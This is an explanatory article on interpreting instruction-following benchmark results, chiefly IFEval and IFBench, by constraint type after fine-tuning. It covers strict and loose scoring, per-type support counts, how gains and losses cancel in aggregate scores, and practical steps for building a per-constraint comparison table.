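# Reading instruction-following benchmarks by category after fine-tuning

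## Instruction-following benchmarks and how they are scored

An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of prompts for measuring how reliably a language model does what a user asks, including details such as length, layout and wording. Developers run one before and after they change a model and compare the results, usually as a single percentage. This aggregate score combines very different requirements, such as leaving out commas and answering in a particular language, and a model can get better at one while it gets worse at another. A breakdown gives each kind of requirement its own row, with the number of examples behind it. Reading a breakdown requires knowing what the benchmark contains and how software decides whether a response passes or fails.

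### Fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, its weights. Developers set the weights in a long first round of training on a great deal of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round afterwards on narrower data: medical dialogues, say, or good answers to everyday requests. In a before-and-after comparison the base model is simply the starting point, and it may already be a finished chat model. (Elsewhere in the field "base model" often means one fresh from its first training.)

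Full fine-tuning changes every weight in a model, while adapter training leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small set of new ones. The common adapter method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a large weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA adds two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and perhaps 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The network then computes with W + BA (up to a scaling factor). W holds about 16.8 million weights, and the two thin matrices together hold about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Adapters therefore take fewer computing resources to train and are easy to share. A user can also switch one on or off over the same base model, which allows a clean comparison of the model with and without it. But every response passes through the adapter, so training on medical dialogues can also change how a model formats a poem.

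### What IFEval contains

The most widely used benchmark of this kind is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) built at Google and described in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Human raters are slow and expensive, and a language model acting as judge can be biased or wrong, so IFEval includes only requirements that a short program can verify, such as "Write 450 to 500 words". It excludes requirements like "Write with a funny tone" because "funny" has no exact definition.

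IFEval calls each such requirement an instruction. Later papers often call it a constraint, which avoids confusion with the prompt as a whole. IFEval has 25 constraint types in nine categories, and each type has its own checker, the code that decides whether a response meets the constraint. For example, the length checker takes the response, a relation ("at least"), and a number (400), and returns pass or fail.

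Of the 541 prompts, 305 contain one constraint, 179 contain two and 57 contain three, for a total of 834 constraints. Zhou and colleagues first added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task such as writing an essay. Randomly chosen constraints can contradict each other (five paragraphs in under 20 words), so they used a language model to find and remove illogical prompts. They also used a language model to reword the rest, because a model might otherwise score well just by knowing a stock phrase. Finally, they checked and edited the prompts by hand, though some flawed test cases remain.

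IFEval's checkers don't measure how well a response does the task itself. A 400-word blog post on sleep passes its length constraint whether the advice is sound or dangerous. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, accept this limit, reasoning that a response must meet the constraints to follow the whole prompt. That is reasonable, but a higher IFEval score is not evidence that the answers have improved in any other way.

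### One response, four scores

Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a page from a public collection of evaluation code, gives a real prompt with three constraints. The prompt asks for a summary of the Wikipedia article on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, that has at least 300 words, contains no commas, and highlights at least three sections with markdown asterisks. In the data, these constraints are labelled "length_constraints:number_words", "punctuation:no_comma" and "detectable_format:number_highlighted_sections". Each label gives the category before the colon and the constraint type after it.

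Suppose a model opens with the line "Sure, here is the summary you asked for:" and then writes 296 words that contain three highlighted headings and no commas. The opening line has eight words, so the whole response has 304.

Strict scoring checks the response exactly as written. The length passes and so do the highlights, but there is a comma after "Sure", so the comma constraint fails. Loose scoring exists for cases like this one, where a polite opening or a bit of formatting trips the checker. It allows three clean-ups:

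- removing markdown font markers, chiefly single and double asterisks
- removing the first line, which is often an introduction
- removing the last line, which is often a sign-off

The code applies every combination of these, including none, to produce eight versions of the response. A constraint passes if any version satisfies it.

| | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| No commas | fail | pass |
| At least three highlighted sections | pass | pass |
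| 300 words or more | pass | pass |
| Constraint-level result | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Prompt-level result | fail | pass |

Constraint-level accuracy, called instruction-level accuracy in IFEval, is the share of all constraints that the model met. Prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which the model met every constraint, so a response that meets two of three constraints counts as a failure.

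The prompt passes the loose check even though no single version of the response meets all three constraints, because each constraint can pass on a different version. The response must lose its first line to avoid the comma but keep it to reach 300 words. Zhou and colleagues warn of a related problem, that a response over a word limit can pass once a line is removed. They treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

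The choice of score affects the result considerably. In November 2023, GPT-4 scored 76.9% at prompt level and 83.6% at constraint level under strict scoring, and 79.3% and 85.4% under loose scoring. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored between 43.1% and 59.1% on the same four measures.

Most of the gap between the two levels is arithmetic. If a model meets each constraint with probability p, independently of the others, the expected prompt-level accuracy is

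(305p + 179p² + 57p³) / 541.

When p is 0.836, GPT-4's strict constraint-level rate, the formula gives 76.4%, which is within a point of the real figure. For PaLM 2 S, it gives 43.5%, and the real figure is 43.1%. A wide gap between the levels therefore needs no special explanation, such as trouble following several constraints at once.

Published IFEval figures do not all use the same score. Dong and colleagues report prompt-level strict accuracy, following the developers of DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2. Inspect Evals averages all four IFEval scores, and so does *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), a study of how to select fine-tuning data, which calls the average the standard protocol. For GPT-4 in 2023, the average is 81.3%, more than four points above the prompt-level strict score for the same responses. The names of the scores can also be misleading. *Cross-Relational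 Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) uses a symbol that looks like "instruction accuracy" for the prompt-level score, while IFEval's "instruction-level accuracy" is the constraint-level score. Anyone comparing figures from different papers should first check how each paper defines its score.

A breakdown by constraint type leaves less choice in how to score. The Raymond III prompt contains constraints of three types, so a prompt-level pass or fail can't be attributed to any one type. It is more natural to score each constraint separately, and Zhou and colleagues used constraint-level strict accuracy for their chart of the categories.

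### How many examples each type has

The support of a rate is the number of scored examples it is calculated from. *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025) extends IFEval to French, Spanish and Japanese, and reports the support of every instruction type in the English original.

| Category | Support | Constraint types and the support of each |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 163 | forbidden words 49; keyword a set number of times 42; include keywords 39; letter a set number of times 33 |
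| Detectable format | 157 | highlighted sections 48; title in double angle brackets 37; bullet points 31; JSON output 17; multiple sections 14; choose from these options 10 |
| Length | 143 | number of words 52; number of sentences 52; number of paragraphs 27; number of paragraphs plus a set first word in one of them 12 |
| Change case | 89 | all lowercase 39; all capitals 25; frequency of all-capital words 25 |
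| Start/end | 67 | whole response in quotation marks 41; set closing phrase 26 |
| Punctuation | 66 | no commas 66 |
| Combination | 65 | repeat the prompt before answering 41; two different responses 24 |
| Detectable content | 53 | placeholders in square brackets 27; postscript 26 |
| Language | 31 | respond only in a given language 31 |
| **All** | **834** | |

The number of examples per instruction type ranges from 10 for "choose from these options" to 66 for "no commas", and 11 of the 25 types have fewer than 30. If one response changes from fail to pass, the pass rate rises by 10 percentage points for "choose from these options" or 1.5 for "no commas". In either case, the constraint-level score for the whole benchmark rises by 0.12 points.

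Support also determines how much each constraint type counts towards the constraint-level score. "No commas" counts for more than the four rarest types combined, which have 53 examples in total. There is no sign that anyone chose these weights to reflect what users care about, since the constraints were added to the prompts at random and the filtering came afterwards.

The punctuation and language categories contain one instruction type each, so the category score is also the type score. Detectable format contains six types, some with little in common, such as wrapping an answer in JSON and picking one option from a list. The types also differ in difficulty. Dussolle and colleagues averaged strict scores over eight models and four languages. Of the types that occur in all four languages, JSON output scored lowest at 67.5%, followed by the set-first-word type at 67.6%, while the postscript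 type reached 97.8%. Those averages mix languages, so they are only a rough guide to the English prompts. The two hardest types, where models have the most room to change, have only 17 and 12 English examples, among the fewest of any type in IFEval.

### IFBench and FollowBench

IFEval is public and has only 25 constraint types, so developers can train on them, and many do. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models had overfitted to these types. Models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the leading models, scored below 50% on unseen constraints.

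Those new constraints make up IFBench, which has 58 constraint types, none of them in IFEval. Like IFEval, it uses code to check responses and has strict and loose scores. The prompts come from real conversations between users and chatbots, with one or two constraints added to most of them. Many of the constraints are peculiar, such as using only words whose length is a prime number or starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The types fall into seven categories: format (14), words (13), custom (11), count (9), ratio (5), sentence (3) and copy (3).

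Similar labels in IFEval and IFBench can refer to different requirements. IFEval's punctuation category forbids commas, while IFBench's punctuation type, in the count category, requires the response to use every standard punctuation mark at least once.

Pyatkin and colleagues report a test set of 300 prompts, and the release on the *IFBench* page of Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit laboratory behind the benchmark) has 300 rows. Stanford AIMS Lab's copy of *IFBench* has 294, so it helps to count the rows in whichever copy a score comes from. Each prompt has at most two constraints, so 300 prompts can supply an average of only about five to ten examples per type. A typical IFBench type thus has no more examples than the rarest type in IFEval. That is very few for a breakdown by type, and even the categories with three types will be small. Liquid AI, which develops small models,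 samples five responses to each prompt when it runs IFBench, for 1,500 in all, and reports prompt-level loose accuracy. The extra responses make the score on those 300 prompts less noisy but don't add new prompts.

FollowBench tests content, situation, style, format and example constraints at increasing levels of difficulty. According to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, a strong language model judges the responses.

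### Where current models stand

Leading models already score close to the maximum on IFEval. In 2025, Dong and colleagues tested 46 models on a corrected copy of the benchmark, and GPT-5 came first with 95.9% prompt-level accuracy under strict scoring. That leaves about 22 failed prompts out of 541 to divide among 25 constraint types. A breakdown by constraint type can still show where such a model got worse, but it can show very little improvement.

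Developers have since reported slightly higher scores. In model cards collected by LLM Reference's *IFEval* page, Sarvam reported 96.5% for its 105-billion-weight model in November 2026, again using strict prompt-level scoring. Liquid AI reported 96.7% the same month for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, so small models no longer necessarily score low.

Most small models have not reached that level, though, and their scores vary widely. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-VL-3B for Better and Faster Vision Capabilities for the Edge* compares eight models with two to eight billion weights, whose IFEval scores range from 32.4% to 87.9%. People with modest hardware fine-tune models of this size, and doing so does change their scores. In *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, Wei, Su and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics problems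 alone, and its average success on IFEval rose by 6.5 percentage points.

IFBench has more headroom. Grok 4.3 ranks first in Artificial Analysis's independent ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%. Ai2 (2026) reported in May that the leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, even though one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked near the top of Artificial Analysis's general index. Among the eight small models in Liquid AI's comparison, the best IFBench score is 39.2%, and the same model has the best IFEval score, 87.9%.

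## How an unchanged total can contain large gains and losses

A model's constraint-level accuracy on IFEval can be 81.4% both before and after fine-tuning even if the model has become better at avoiding commas and worse at producing JSON. The score depends only on how many of the 834 constraints the model met, not on which ones, so gains in one category can offset losses in another.

### The aggregate shift as a weighted sum

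Take one constraint type with n constraints, out of N in the whole benchmark. If the base model meets a share b of them, the type adds n × b passes to the base model's total. If the fine-tuned model meets a share f, the type adds n × f passes to the new total. Adding up the passes for all types and dividing by N gives each model's constraint-level accuracy. Both models answer the same prompts, so n and N don't change between the runs, and subtracting one accuracy from the other gives

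aggregate shift = sum over all types of (n / N) × (f − b).

The aggregate shift is the sum of the shifts for each type, each multiplied by that type's share of the constraints. This is exact and assumes nothing about how the model behaves. It also holds for the nine categories, or for any other grouping that puts each constraint in exactly one group. It requires a score for every constraint in both runs. If some responses are missing from one run, the two runs cover different sets of constraints and the sum no longer equals the aggregate shift.

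The table below combines IFEval's real supports, as Dussolle and colleagues counted them, with made-up results for a base model and a fine-tuned one.

| Constraint type | Support | Met by base model | Met by fine-tuned model | Shift of the type (points) | Effect on the aggregate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 66 | 45 | 60 | +22.7 | +1.80 |
| Letter a set number of times | 33 | 20 | 26 | +18.2 | +0.72 |
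| JSON output | 17 | 14 | 6 | −47.1 | −0.96 |
| Respond only in a given language | 31 | 30 | 22 | −25.8 | −0.96 |
| Choose from these options | 10 | 10 | 5 | −50.0 | −0.60 |
| The other 20 types | 677 | 560 | 560 | 0 | 0 |
| **All** | **834** | **679** | **679** | **0** | **0** |

The model gains 21 passes on two instruction types and loses 21 on three others, so the total stays at 679. But it now follows "choose from these options" instructions only half as often as before and JSON instructions less than half as often, which someone using the model to fill in a database would notice within minutes.

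A model can fail every instance of a rare constraint type with little effect on the total. If the base model met all ten "choose from these options" constraints and the fine-tuned model met none, the total would fall by 10/834, or 1.2 points. Ten more passes on "no commas", a rise of 15 points for that type, would cancel the fall.

Grouping the types into categories can still hide the losses. JSON output and "choose from these options" both belong to detectable format, a category of 157 constraints. In the example, the category has 13 fewer passes, a fall of only 8.3 points, because its other four types didn't change. A reader of the category table would see a moderate decline in formatting and could easily miss that these two types had each lost at least half their passes.

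The change in the overall score also depends on how it is weighted. In the example, the score doesn't change if every constraint counts equally. For the same responses, the average falls by 0.9 points if the nine categories count equally, and by 3.3 points if the 25 types do. Weighting types equally gives rare types more influence, but it also makes the average less steady. A single flip (an example that passes with one model and fails with the other) on "choose from these options" moves the 25-type average by 0.4 points, compared with 0.12 for the ordinary constraint-level score.

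### Prompt-level accuracy loses more detail

Prompt-level accuracy has no such formula, because a constraint type's effect on it depends on the other constraints in each prompt. A response that breaks one constraint has already failed its prompt, so breaking a second doesn't lower the score further. Likewise, meeting a constraint that the base model missed doesn't raise the score if the response still breaks another constraint in the same prompt.

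In IFEval, 529 of the 834 constraints share a prompt with at least one other, so the prompt-level score can miss gains and losses on them. Suppose a model meets each constraint with a probability of 80%, independently of the rest. Then about 16% of constraints are in a prompt where another constraint fails, and gaining or losing one of them doesn't change the prompt-level score. For a model that meets 60% of constraints, the figure is about 30%, so the score misses more gains and losses when the model is weaker. Changes that do affect the prompt-level score move it by 0.18 points per prompt, compared with 0.12 points per constraint in the constraint-level score.

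The two scores can even move in opposite directions. Take two prompts with three constraints each. The base model meets all three in one prompt and none in the other, while the fine-tuned model meets two in each:

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints met, prompt A | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Constraints met, prompt B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Constraint-level accuracy | 50% | 67% |
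| Prompt-level accuracy | 50% | 0% |

Whether this is progress depends on how the model is used. Someone who edits every draft by hand would probably prefer the fine-tuned model because it leaves two faults to fix instead of three. A program that rejects any response with a fault would not benefit.

In the larger example, constraint-level accuracy stayed at 81.4%, but prompt-level accuracy could still change. It would rise by 3.9 points if each of the 21 gains completed a different prompt and every loss occurred in a prompt that had already failed, and it could fall by as much in the reverse case. A developer who reports only prompt-level accuracy might therefore announce an improvement or a decline even though the model met the same number of constraints.

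### Gains and losses between GPT versions

Large changes can cancel, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish how often they do. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Beyond the Mean* that a two-point gain fits at least three patterns: a slight improvement everywhere, a large improvement on a few items with no change elsewhere, or a mixture of gains and losses in which the gains outweigh the losses. Telling these apart requires comparing the two models item by item.

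A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. According to Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, the idea came from computer vision and reached language models in 2021. They examined five updates of open models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 points. The older models had solved between 43 and 125 of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark, and after each update the new model failed between 10 and 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. But Sheng and Lu took one response per model for each problem, and a model that solves a problem half the time will often pass once and fail once without having changed.

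Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, dealt with this by asking each model every question 50 times. They compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the position of a company that has to move its software to the next model when OpenAI retires the current one. They changed only the model's name in each request and used medium reasoning effort throughout. The 900 items were 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 IFBench prompts. They collected 135,000 responses in July and August 2026.

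An item counted as reliably changed if its two pass rates differed by at least 20 percentage points and the difference was statistically significant by a Fisher exact test, corrected for testing many items at once. An item that went from 25 passes in 50 to 33, a rise of 16 points, therefore didn't count. Items whose true difference almost certainly lay within 20 points in either direction counted as practically equivalent, and the rest as inconclusive.

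Xu and Wu then checked how many changes this rule would report if the models were identical. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from two models, dealt them at random into two sets of 50, and ran the whole classification again as if each set came from a different model. They did this 1,000 times. For every upgrade and benchmark, at least 95% of these shuffles produced no reliable changes at all, so luck in sampling can't explain results like these:

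| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably improved | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
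| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

Every row has substantial changes in both directions. On IFBench, GPT-5.5 scored only 1.9 points higher than GPT-5.4, but 34 prompts became reliably more likely to pass and 25, or one in twelve, became reliably less likely to pass. This result doesn't depend on the 20-point threshold. With a 10-point threshold, 12.7% of prompts became more likely to pass and 9.0% less likely, and with a 25-point threshold the shares are 10.0% and 7.3%.

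Some changes also reversed in the next version. About 20% of IFBench prompts changed reliably from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and about 20% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 24% differed reliably between GPT-5.4 and Sol. A company that skipped GPT-5.5 would have seen less disruption.

#### The drop that loose scoring removed

The IFBench score fell 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to Sol under strict scoring, but only 0.04 points under loose scoring. Almost all of the strict-score decline therefore came from responses that would have passed without an introductory line, a sign-off or some font markers.

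The counts behind these scores show the same pattern. Each model gave 15,000 IFBench responses. Xu and Wu classed almost the same number as plainly wrong, 4,528 for GPT-5.5 and 4,534 for Sol, but format failures rose from 771 to 1,352. Whether Sol is worse at following instructions therefore depends on how the output is used. A person may not care about an extra line at the top, but a program that expects an exact format may reject the response. Xu and Wu recommend reporting both scores for this reason. A reader given only one total, under either kind of scoring, would not see that the answer depends on the use.

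#### What one run would have shown

Most people who compare a model before and after fine-tuning run the benchmark once per model. To see what that would have missed, Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 responses at random for each item and model, and applied their rule to these single results. The rule found none of the 457 reliable changes across the nine rows, because the difference between one pass and one failure can never be statistically significant.

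The raw flips are more informative. Of the 396 items that flipped in the single runs, just over half (207) had reliably changed in the same direction, 18 had reliably changed in the opposite direction, and the rest were practically equivalent or inconclusive. About half of the reliable changes (232 of 457) produced no flip. A list of flipped prompts from one run is therefore a reasonable place to start looking, but any particular prompt on it may not have changed, and many that did change will be missing.

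Even the total varied between runs. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, in single runs, 42 IFBench prompts went from fail to pass and 19 went from pass to fail, a gain of 7.7 points, but the average gain over 50 runs was only 1.9 points. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the single runs showed 32 gains and 31 losses, although the score had really fallen by 2.0 points. A total that looks unchanged can therefore be a small decline offset by chance.

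These findings apply only to a limited extent to a fine-tuned model. Xu and Wu studied new versions from a vendor, which may differ from earlier versions in far more ways than a fine-tuned model differs from its original. They also chose benchmarks on which the three models' results had room to change. They left out IFEval because only 8 of 30 sample prompts gave intermediate pass rates for at least one model, compared with 17 of 30 for IFBench. The shares of changed items would presumably be smaller on an easier benchmark, though a small model that often fails IFEval prompts would have more room to change.

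Their results are also about single items, which can change a great deal while category scores stay the same. If the 34 improved prompts and the 25 worse ones were spread evenly over IFBench's seven categories, each category would show roughly the same small gain as the total. A breakdown by category is only useful if the losses cluster in some kinds of instruction and the gains in others.

### Equal totals, opposite profiles

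Gains and losses cluster in several published comparisons. Cacioli found that Llama 3.1 scored slightly higher than Llama 3 on a test of 2,000 questions, but more physics questions showed a reliable decline than a reliable improvement. Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, law was the subject that declined. On IFEval, *Instruction-Tuned, but Not More Verifiable Instruction-Following* (2026) reports gains on some constraint types and losses on others for a LoRA adapter that did not improve the aggregate score.

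The clearest pair of profiles comes from a different kind of benchmark. *GroundAct* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has language models control agents in simulated rooms described in text. The tasks fall into seven categories, from simple commands ("place the cup on the table") to jobs where the agent has to work out that it needs a tool or a partner. The overall score is the plain average of the seven success rates, so each category counts equally, however few tasks it contains.

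| Category | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command | 96.6% | 94.1% | −2.5 |
| Collaboration on request | 90.0% | 92.0% | +2.0 |
| Tool use | 80.0% | 85.8% | +5.8 |
| Comparing properties, such as weight | 77.8% | 41.9% | −35.9 |
| Collaboration without being asked | 77.5% | 84.5% | +7.0 |
| Several kinds of reasoning at once | 69.2% | 70.6% | +1.4 |
| Several kinds of reasoning, with a partner | 32.0% | 48.5% | +16.5 |
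| **Overall** | **74.7%** | **73.9%** | **−0.8** |

The overall scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are too close to help a buyer choose between them, but GPT-4o succeeds almost twice as often when it has to find the heaviest box, and DeepSeek-R1 is well ahead on the hardest joint tasks. The overall score is again a weighted sum, with a weight of one seventh for each category. The category differences add up to −5.7 points, so the overall difference is −0.8 points. Equal weights prevent a large category from outweighing a small one, but one model's lead in some categories can still cancel the other's lead elsewhere.

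GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 come from different companies, so their different profiles are not very surprising. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 is closer to comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because V3 has the same foundations but lacks R1's long training in step-by-step reasoning. R1's overall score is 5.6 points higher than V3's. It scores 21.5 points higher on collaboration without being asked, but 14.4 points lower on comparing properties. A developer who saw the total rise would have even less reason to look for a loss than one who saw it stay the same.

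Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 20,000 examples of correct actions by a much larger Qwen model. The overall score rose from 2.3% to 31.5%. Success on direct commands rose from 0.6% to 76.3%, but success on collaboration without being asked rose only from 1.5% to 5.5%. Nothing got worse, but the 29-point overall gain is a poor guide to how the model now handles joint tasks.

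Sometimes the categories all move in the same direction. Pyatkin and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model by rewarding responses that passed code checks like IFEval's, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. All four IFBench categories they list improved, with gains ranging from 7.8 points for counting to 41.1 points for constraints on words. The training targeted a broad mixture of constraints, which may be why none of these categories declined. A developer who trains on medical dialogues or customer emails doesn't have that reason to expect every category to improve.

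### When the aggregate is the right figure

The aggregate is still useful because it covers by far the most examples, with 834 constraints against ten for the rarest type, "choose from these options". Chance variation in a pass rate shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of examples, so the aggregate is about nine times steadier than the rate for that type. A fall of 50 points on that type means five fewer passing responses, and some of those could be due to chance. Significance tests can help to judge such a fall, but they can't make up for having only ten examples.

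The aggregate is also harder to report selectively. A developer who decides in advance to report one total must publish it whatever the result, but with 25 rows, a developer can nearly always find a type that improved, and a critic can nearly always find one that got worse. Developers also often have to decide whether to release the new model or keep the old one, and they can't decide that from a table of gains and losses without some view of how much each row matters.

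The constraint-level score measures how often the model will meet a constraint if a user's requests contain the various constraints in the same proportions as IFEval. For such a user, the model in the worked example would produce fewer misplaced commas and more broken JSON, but its overall failure rate would be the same. The gains and losses therefore cancel, assuming that all failures are equally serious, which they seldom are.

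Few users have that mixture. Suppose JSON output makes up half of the constraints a company cares about, and the other half follows IFEval's proportions. With these weights, the formula gives a loss of about 23 points instead of no change, even though the model is the same. This figure is more relevant to the company but much less reliable, because half of its weight rests on 17 examples.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a more general reason why averages can mislead users. It compares a model's knowledge to a bridge on pillars, with short, stiff spans where the model knows a lot and long, sagging ones where it has to guess. If the spans are alternately two and eight metres long, the average span is five metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 6.8 metres. The bridge is theoretical and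 the numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an evaluator and a user can average over the same weaknesses and get different answers. In Gans's model, a user who can see where the long spans are can avoid them, and so benefit from a tool that would be too risky to use blindly. A breakdown is therefore useful even when the aggregate is accurate. For example, the company with the JSON problem could keep the old model for JSON and use the new one for everything else.

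A company with enough data of its own can avoid the problem of borrowed weights. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, built a model for more than 200 applications inside one company. They judged the prompts in IFEval and IFBench to be unrepresentative of what these applications send. In a sample of 2,500 responses, 21% of the failures were format errors, such as broken JSON or the wrong length, and another 17% were violations of other instructions. So they took real requests, had a language model extract the constraints, and generated code to check them. About a third of the requests passed the quality checks, leaving 1,000 prompts with some 1,800 checkers. JSON constraints, which cover required fields, value types and lengths, are much more common than in IFEval. An aggregate score over these prompts is much closer to what the company needs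 to know, because it gives more weight to the types of constraint that its applications use often.

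## Building the breakdown

A breakdown requires a saved response from each model to every prompt, the benchmark's own checkers, and some counting. The counting is easy, so the comparison is more likely to go wrong because the two models answered under different conditions or the two runs cover different sets of constraints.

### Running both models under the same conditions

The base model and the fine-tuned model should answer the same copy of the prompts with the same settings. Running the base model again is better than using its published scores, because evaluators choose different settings. On IFBench, for example, Liquid AI samples at a temperature of 0.6 with no fixed seed, and NVIDIA packages the benchmark in two versions, one with plain settings and one with settings that match Artificial Analysis's.

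The chat template is the easiest setting to get wrong. It is the set of markers placed around a user's message to show a chat model where the message starts and ends. Without them, the model may treat the prompt as text to continue. The widely used open-source evaluation tool lm-evaluation-harness applies no chat template unless the user asks for one, according to its *Entry Points* documentation. It logs a warning only if the model's settings contain "inst" or "chat". An original model called "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct" would trigger the warning, but a fine-tuned copy in a folder called "support-emails-v2" would not. If a developer saw no warning for the copy and so turned the template on only for the original, the difference in scores would reflect the template as well as the fine-tuning.

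Sometimes the fine-tuning used a new template. Giving both models the old template isolates the effect of the new weights but may handicap the fine-tuned model. Giving each model its own template is closer to what users will get, but it changes the template and the weights together. Running the fine-tuned model with both templates separates the two effects and takes one extra run.

Decoding settings determine how software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities the model assigns. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives nearly the same response every time. Sampling draws tokens at random, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Either method works for a breakdown if both models use it. The length limit, the largest number of tokens a response may contain, should also be high and the same for both models.

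lm-evaluation-harness can also save responses in a cache to avoid generating them twice. The name of the cache file comes from a path that the user supplies and doesn't include the model's name, so each model needs its own path. Otherwise the second run may reuse the first model's responses, and every row of the breakdown will show a shift of exactly zero. The tool stores any overridden generation settings, the random seeds and its own code version with the results, so a reader can check afterwards that two runs match.

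### What the existing tools report

IFEval's official scoring script already produces most of a breakdown. It prints prompt-level and constraint-level accuracy, then accuracy for each category and each constraint type, once for strict scoring and once for loose (Google Research, 2024). But it prints only rates, so a reader can't tell that 0.5 for "choose from these options" means five out of ten. The script already counts the constraints behind each rate, and printing those counts takes a small code change.

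Many developers never see these rows because they run IFEval through another tool. Inspect Evals reports the four totals and their average, and EvalScope lists the same four as its metrics. The wrapper in IBM's *Instruction following metrics* calls Google's code, which returns a pass or fail for every constraint, but the wrapper keeps only two totals and a list of which prompts passed in full.

None of this matters much if the responses still exist. lm-evaluation-harness saves every response by default when run from Python, and Google's script can score a saved file without running the model again. The script finds each response by the exact text of its prompt, so it stops with an error if another tool has altered a prompt, even by a space. For the same reason, if the file contains five responses to the same prompt, the script scores only the last.

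### One record per constraint

The rows of a breakdown come from a longer table with one record for each constraint and model. In the Raymond III example, the invented response opened with a polite line and ran to 304 words. It produces three records:

| Prompt key | Position | Constraint type | Parameters | Strict | Loose | Words | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1 | punctuation:no_comma | none | fail | pass | 304 | no |
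| 1000 | 2 | detectable_format:number_highlighted_sections | 3 highlights | pass | pass | 304 | no |
| 1000 | 3 | length_constraints:number_words | at least 300 | pass | pass | 304 | no |

Each prompt's key is its number in the dataset. The key and the constraint's position in the prompt together identify the same constraint in both runs. The key also shows which constraints come from the same response. Those constraints are not independent, and Inspect Evals accounts for this when it calculates standard errors.

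Google's script saves the response and whether each constraint passed, but not the parameters, which have to come from the prompt file. EvalScope's documentation prints the full entry for this prompt. Each constraint has 24 parameter slots, nearly all of them empty, and only the filled ones are worth keeping. They can be used later to split a constraint type, for example into short and long word limits. Response length is also useful because a change in length can affect many constraint types at once.

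The rest is a join and a count:

```
for model in [base, tuned]:
    for prompt in prompts:
        response = saved_response(model, prompt.key)
        for i, c in enumerate(prompt.constraints):
            record[model, prompt.key, i] = {
                type:       c.type,
                parameters: c.parameters,
                strict:     passes_strict(response, c),
                loose:      passes_loose(response, c),
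                words:      word_count(response),
                cut_off:    response.hit_length_limit }

stop unless both models have the same (key, i) pairs

for each (key, i):
    b = record[base,  key, i].strict
    t = record[tuned, key, i].strict
    type = record[base, key, i].type
    for row in [type, category_of[type], "all"]:
        support[row]      += 1
        base_passes[row]  += b
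        tuned_passes[row] += t
        gained[row]       += (t and not b)
        lost[row]         += (b and not t)

for each row:
    shift[row] = (tuned_passes[row] - base_passes[row]) / support[row]
```

Two checks catch most errors in the join. The supports of the 25 types should add up to 834, and the rates in the "all" row should equal the constraint-level accuracies that Google's script prints. Checking the type labels also helps, because the tool described in context-bench's *IFEval Checker* counts any type it doesn't recognise as passed, so a misspelled label would get a perfect score.

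The finished table might look like this. The pass counts are the invented ones from the earlier example, with the gains and losses added and one more type given its own row:

| Constraint type | Support | Base | Fine-tuned | Shift (points) | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No commas | 66 | 68.2% | 90.9% | +22.7 | 18 | 3 |
| Letter a set number of times | 33 | 60.6% | 78.8% | +18.2 | 9 | 3 |
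| Number of words | 52 | 82.7% | 82.7% | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| JSON output | 17 | 82.4% | 35.3% | −47.1 | 1 | 9 |
| Respond only in a given language | 31 | 96.8% | 71.0% | −25.8 | 0 | 8 |
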